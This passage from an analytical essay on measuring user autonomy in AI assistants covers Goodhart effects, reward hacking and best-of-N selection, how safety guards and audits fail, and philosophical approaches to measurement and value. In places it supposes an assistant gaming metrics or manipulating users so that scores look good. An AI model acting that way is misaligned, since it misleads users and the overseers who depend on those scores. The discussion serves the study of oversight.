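The simplest protection is to optimise less. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, choosing among 16 drafts gives a larger real gain than choosing among 1,000. Heitzig and Potham's soft maximisation of human power is based on similar reasoning. But the company can't find the right stopping point by watching the score, because the score keeps rising after the real gain has started to fall. Mild optimisation isn't always safe either. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, even a restricted method can exploit the metric that overrates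 a common output, reaching a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reducing optimisation pressure can't fix a reward signal that was already unreliable.

Using several indicators works well if their errors are independent. When value and error have equal variance, half the gain in a single score is real. Averaging four such scores raises the real share to 80%. But if half of each score's error variance is shared with the others, averaging four scores raises it to only 62%, and no number of scores can raise it above 67%. Five language models trained on similar labels may therefore add less information than a single count of how many users later reversed their decisions.

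Ruan and colleagues propose tracking human flourishing in six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They would add real-time indicators, such as sickness absence, because surveys are too slow and expensive for many companies. They suggest that AI systems maximise *α*Π + *β*F, where Π is profit or output and F is flourishing, with *β* approaching 1 as production becomes abundant.

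Making flourishing a target would invite the Goodhart effect. But the proposed measure is not meant to be treated as a single number to maximise regardless of other harms. The proposal would set a minimum for each dimension and rule out unacceptable losses for any group. In its hypothetical example, a firm uses AI to raise output by 15% and cut errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy and security, so the project doesn't automatically pass.

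Minimums prevent a gain in one dimension from hiding a loss in another. But they apply to measured values, so an assistant could meet the minimum for reported autonomy by persuading people to expect less. Sickness absence is hard to interpret because, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge, it may rise either when people are less healthy or when they have better access to sick leave.

In a companion paper, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that flourishing metrics will suffer from the Goodhart effect if people treat them as targets without safeguards. The proposed safeguards include changing the indicators from time to time, having independent bodies control them, and commissioning audits that try to break them. Ruan concedes that the theory "reduces but cannot eliminate proxy failure". Neither paper tests how much the safeguards would reduce it.

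Changing the indicators and using an independent auditor would probably help against different problems. Changing the indicators makes the metric harder to game, since nobody can prepare for a question they haven't seen, but it does little if every indicator relies on reports from people the system has influenced. An independent auditor has less reason than the company to overlook a bad result, but may use the same flawed test.

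Regularly checking the metric against slower, more careful judgement addresses more of these problems. Ruan recommends checking quick indicators against richer measures, much as Landesberg and Narayan check a cheap judge against an expensive one. The company could interview a random sample of users each month, count the decisions they made themselves, and compare them with people without access to the assistant. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect human checking of this kind to become scarce as AI systems produce more than people can review.

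### Does a second metric restart the regress?

The company might add a second model to block manipulative replies, then pick the remaining reply with the highest autonomy score. This filter will also make mistakes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies how the errors of two such models interact. An unsafe reply is selected when the filter fails to block it and the scoring model mistakenly rates it highest.

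Suppose 10% of drafts are manipulative, the guard catches 95% of them, and the score overrates manipulation so badly that a manipulative draft will be sent if any gets through. With 16 drafts, the guard cuts the chance of sending a manipulative reply from 81% to 8%. With 1,000 drafts, the chance is 99% even with the guard, because at least one manipulative draft will almost certainly get past it.

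The guard also has to be validated against a reference standard, but this may be easier than validating the score. A guard that looks only for false statements doesn't need a theory of autonomy, and people can check its results against the facts. The guard adds little if it shares the score's faults, which is why Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence.

The company needs at least one check that the assistant isn't optimised to pass. Keeping the check out of training isn't enough, because the company can optimise against an audit without meaning to if it keeps making new versions until one passes. If each bad version has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will pass. The company could reduce this risk by finding out why a version failed before trying again, and by using new conversations and new auditors each time.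 The auditors should include people who have never used the assistant, since it has had no chance to change what they expect.

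## Settling the measure by agreement, or doing without one

Even independent auditors need some view of what autonomy is. The company could accept this and ask whose view the score should reflect. Or it could give up on a single score, hoping to make fewer such judgements.

### Using people's own standards

Haybron and Tiberius (2015), in *Well-Being Policy*, ask which conception of wellbeing a government should promote when its citizens disagree. They defend pragmatic subjectivism, the view that, out of respect for persons, the government should promote whatever the people affected see as good for them rather than assume a conception of its own. For example, it would promote pleasure for hedonists and excellence for followers of Aristotle. This is a rule for policy, so someone could believe that pleasure is the only good and still think the government shouldn't act on that belief.

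Haybron and Tiberius add that policy should follow people's values, not their mere preferences. If Nadia thinks her life goes better when she sleeps, her sleep counts for more than her urge to scroll at midnight. But someone has to tell her values from her urges, which requires the same assumption as interpreting her choices. The hypnotised devotee's commitment to the movement would also count as a value, since she sincerely sees the movement as good for her.

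People's own standards also don't provide a way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. If a new assistant gives a hedonist more pleasure but makes an Aristotelian lazier, neither person's standard determines whether the gain outweighs the loss. And if a user sees no benefit in making his own decisions, concern for his wellbeing would give the company no reason to protect his autonomy.

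Pragmatic subjectivism replaces many value judgements with the single judgement that policy should respect people's own views of what is good for them. That judgement is explicit and widely shared, though anyone who thinks a contented servant is badly off will want exceptions.

### Building the measure together

Life-satisfaction surveys seem to put this idea into practice, because people can consider whatever matters to them when they answer. In an interview summarised by CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, Alexandrova objects that a satisfaction rating shows how well someone thinks she is doing, but not what she thinks matters. People who care about injustice in their town may still be quite satisfied with their own lives.

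In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) want the people being measured to help design the measure. They describe three ways to handle a concept like wellbeing, which both describes and evaluates. Researchers can turn it into a technical term, make the value judgement themselves, or leave that judgement to a legitimate political process. The first may be fine for highly theoretical work, and the second when a finding would hold under any definition. They prefer the third when research is likely to affect policy.

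They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial difficulty and wanted to know what "thriving" meant for them. First, 1,550 of the charity's users answered a survey. A working group of four people who had experienced financial hardship, five staff and three academics then interviewed one another and developed a theory from what they heard. Twelve more people with experience of hardship suggested improvements to it at a workshop.

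The resulting model, presented in Turn2us' *A Model of Thriving*, compares a thriving person to a tree. The roots and soil are means, such as secure housing, health and freedom from discrimination. The trunk and branches are the process of finding out what kind of life suits you. The leaves and flowers are outcomes, including good relationships, a sense of purpose and being in charge of your own life. Pleasure and life satisfaction hardly came up. One participant said she would have called herself satisfied while she was living with an abusive husband, so the group raised the problem of adaptive preferences on its own.

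The project didn't produce a finished measure. Alexandrova and Fabian report that no single measure would have suited all of the charity's work. Long surveys were too much to ask of someone desperate for money, and standard wellbeing questions barely registered the effects of the charity's help. The group had made progress on specification and had some possible questions, but it still had most of the validation to do.

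Validation can also undo what people have agreed. Alexandrova and Fabian note that statisticians sometimes drop a question about an ability patients consider crucial to their quality of life because the answers have the wrong statistical properties. They would let patients contest such decisions, even if the resulting scale is technically worse.

### What seismologists gave up

In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) thinks this conflict may be hard to avoid. Proposals to fit measures to the values of the people affected assume that researchers could develop a successful quantitative scale in many ways, one for each group's values. But even physicists often took decades or centuries to find one way. Ohnesorge counts a quantitative scale as successful only if it is at least an interval scale, and argues that nobody has yet shown that measures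 of wellbeing or mental health meet that standard.

Before seismologists found a successful scale, they measured earthquakes by intensity. The ten-level Rossi–Forel scale, for example, combined seismograph readings with effects that residents could see, such as general panic. Researchers used reports from the public to map where the shaking had been worst, which helped show where buildings needed special rules. But nobody had reason to think the steps between levels were equal, and different signs could indicate different levels in the same place.

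In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale of magnitude, *M* = log₁₀(*A*/*A*₀). Here *A* is the largest movement on the seismograph, and *A*₀ is the movement that a standard earthquake would cause at the same distance. A movement ten times as large adds 1 to the magnitude. Keiiti Aki later introduced the moment, which is the product of the area of the fault that slipped, the distance it slipped, and the rigidity of the rock. Seismologists can measure it consistently across regions and instruments.

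Seismologists got this far by changing what "size" meant. Intensity describes how badly each place shook, while the moment describes what happened at the fault and gives one number for the whole earthquake. That number was of little use for mapping danger, so seismologists in this century have revived intensity scales. Ohnesorge concludes that researchers will often have to choose between quantifying something and serving the values that made people want to measure it.

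This applies only partly to autonomy. Seismologists could set panic aside because a single physical event caused all the effects. We don't know of a similar single cause for the various signs that someone has lost autonomy.

The nearest equivalent may be influence. In the earlier example, a recommendation raised the share of nurses who resigned by 15 percentage points. The company could compare assistants on this scale without asking what anybody values. But an assistant that corrected a common mistake about pensions might have the same effect as one that bullied people. Influence, like magnitude, would be measured precisely, but it would not be what people were worried about.

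One of Ohnesorge's own examples also suggests that the conflict isn't universal. Researchers can assign a product's carbon emissions to the country that made it or the country that consumed it. The choice affects which country gets the blame, but both versions are in tonnes. People can choose between them based on their values and still measure emissions on the same scale, though only because scientists already knew how to measure mass.

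The company may not need an interval scale, since it would need equal steps between levels only if it wanted to average the results. It could write its own version of the Rossi–Forel scale, with levels running from "nudged over something minor" to "deceived about a major decision", and use it to choose which conversations a person should read.

### Who has agreed?

If agreement makes a measure legitimate, someone has to find out whether people agree. Turn2us ended its project with another survey, sent to the roughly 5,000 people who received its newsletter. The 17 who replied gave the report an average of 4.06 out of 5 for reflecting their experience. That rating is encouraging, but the scale was uncalibrated and only a few people chose to respond.

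This regress is easier to stop than the original one, because agreement can come from a procedure. If people accept the rules, a committee's seven-to-five vote for a definition decides the matter rather than estimating some hidden quantity of agreement. Somebody still has to choose who votes and on what. According to Ohnesorge, some philosophers would consult the people a measure is used on, while Andrew Schroeder would follow the values of the democratic public. These approaches could easily give different answers here, since the assistant's users may like being told what to do more than the public does.

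Voting can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose three equally large groups vote on what the autonomy score should weight most heavily.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Accurate information | No pressure | Leaving the decision to the user |
| Families | No pressure | Leaving the decision to the user | Accurate information |
| Psychologists | Leaving the decision to the user | Accurate information | No pressure |

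When the three groups compare the options in pairs, accurate information beats no pressure, no pressure beats leaving the decision to the user, and leaving the decision to the user beats accurate information, each by two groups to one. Whichever option the company picks, two of the three groups would have preferred the same other option.

Disagreement about the weights sometimes doesn't affect the choice. In the earlier example, assistant A scored 90 for asking what the user wants and 40 for refraining from pressure, while B scored 60 on both. If asking gets a share *w* of the total weight, A scores 40 + 50*w* overall and B scores 60, so A wins whenever *w* is above 0.4. Two groups that favour weights of 0.5 and 0.9 disagree a great deal about autonomy, but both would choose A. The company needs the groups to agree on the weights only if their preferred weights fall on opposite sides of 0.4.

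### Values without a common scale

All of this assumes that some set of weights would be right, or at least acceptable. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

Suppose the nurse thinks teaching is neither better nor worse than staying on her ward. If the two jobs were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for teaching would make it the better one. But she may reasonably think the extra £100 doesn't make teaching better, in which case the jobs weren't equal to begin with.

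Chang argues that the jobs can still be compared. She imagines a teaching job so bad that it is clearly worse than the job on the ward, then improves it little by little until it matches the one on offer. No single small improvement seems likely to make the jobs impossible to compare.

A single score can't represent parity, because with any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that this suits lengths and weights but not values. The company can't solve the problem by treating scores within 10 points of each other as on a par. Suppose the college offers £100 more, then another £100, and all three versions of the teaching job are on a par with the ward. Each version is better than the last, so each must score over 10 points more. The best then scores over 20 points more than the worst, and the ward can't be within 10 points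 of both.

Some philosophers, including John Broome, think such cases are vague and don't involve a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On either view, a score of 71 for one job and 70 for the other would be misleadingly exact.

Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can settle the matter by committing to one of them. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that fully autonomous robots can't do this. If they are right and the nurse's two jobs are on a par, an assistant that calls teaching the better job is wrong, and may also take away a choice only she can make.

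### Three alternatives to a single score

The same problem can arise when the company compares conversations, since one may inform the nurse better while another leaves her freer to decide. The company has at least three alternatives to giving each conversation an overall score.

| Approach | How the company might use it | What it must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Report accuracy, pressure and other indicators separately | Which indicators to include, and what to do when they conflict |
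| Warning threshold | Have a person read every conversation that crosses a set level | How many missed cases are worth how much extra reading |
| Informed consent | Recommend a job only if the user wants a recommendation and understands what it involves | What she has to understand, and whether she agreed freely |

#### A profile of indicators

Britain's Office for National Statistics once used 41 headline indicators of national wellbeing, according to CRASSH. A set of indicators like this can represent the nurse's choice, because a pay rise improves the teaching job on one indicator without making it better than the ward job on every indicator.

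But without weights, a profile can rank two options only if one is at least as good as the other on every indicator. If each indicator were equally likely to favour either of two assistants, independently of the rest, the chance of the same assistant winning on all of them would be 50% with two indicators, 3% with six and about one in a trillion with 41. Real indicators tend to be positively correlated, so this happens more often in practice, but the company should still expect indicators to conflict.

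Someone then has to decide whether, say, better information makes up for more pressure. The advantage over an index is that this person can look at the particular case and has to defend the decision openly. But a manager who wants to release a new version can usually find an indicator that supports doing so.

An assistant that chooses its own replies can't leave the conflict unresolved in this way. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to recognise when options are incommensurable. Giving the assistant a profile to optimise may therefore not be enough for it to recognise that the nurse faces a hard choice.

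#### A warning threshold

A score used only to apply a threshold has to be accurate only near the cut-off, and its steps don't have to be equal. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are seriously manipulative. With a strict threshold, the score flags 900 of these and 1% of the rest, so people have to read 10,890 conversations. With a looser one, it flags 990 and 10% of the rest, or 100,890 in all. The looser threshold finds 90 more manipulative conversations, but people have to read 90,000 more conversations to find them.

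The company has to decide whether finding one more manipulated user is worth reading a thousand conversations. That is a value judgement, but a much easier one than deciding how many points of honesty make up for a point of pressure. The people reading the conversations also need to know what counts as manipulation, so the company still has to partly define autonomy.

#### Informed consent

Some people in online discussions of AI suggest that a system should act only when the person wants it to and understands the consequences, without trying to measure autonomy. The assistant could ask the nurse whether she wants a recommendation or help thinking, and tell her that recommendations have changed other nurses' decisions. If she still asks for a recommendation, it would give one.

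This handles the deferring patient well, since her request counts in the doctor's favour. It also rules out the misinformed patient's operation, because her consent was based on a false statement. And the company can easily check whether the assistant asked.

It is harder to establish whether the nurse understood. The company could test her on what she had been told, but it would have to choose the questions and the pass mark, and a test before every piece of advice would drive people away. If she took one test and agreed to all future recommendations, that would be less of a nuisance, but her consent would mean less. The devotee could pass any test about her movement and consent to everything, so the rule would also need an account of which influences make consent invalid.

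Consent therefore brings back a smaller version of the original problem. I think it is still the best of the three for advice on major decisions, because it lets the user say in advance how much help she wants. It is less useful for influence that builds up over hundreds of casual conversations, because there is no obvious moment to ask for consent.

### Recording reasons instead of preferences

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Lowe, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems work with structured models of what people value instead of preferences or utility functions. Such a model should help a system distinguish lasting values from passing wants and apply those values in new situations.

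For example, an ordinary preference model might record that the nurse prefers teaching to working on her ward. A structured one might record that she prefers it because she wants to see people learn and to have her evenings free. If the college then asks her to teach in the evenings, the assistant can detect that she has lost one of her reasons for preferring the job. It could also detect if she came to favour teaching without gaining any new reason to.

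Heitzig and Potham object that this approach requires more semantic understanding than their metric of human power does. The system has to work out what "free evenings" means to her, and whether it is her real reason or just the one she finds easiest to admit. Their metric has similar problems, but it doesn't have to interpret each person's reasons.

In return, the nurse can correct a reason far more easily than a number. If the assistant writes that she wants her evenings free, she can reply that she doesn't mind evenings and only hates night shifts. She could hardly correct a weight of 0.37 in the same way. But she might also accept a plausible reason that had never occurred to her, so the company should ask for her own reasons before showing her the assistant's.
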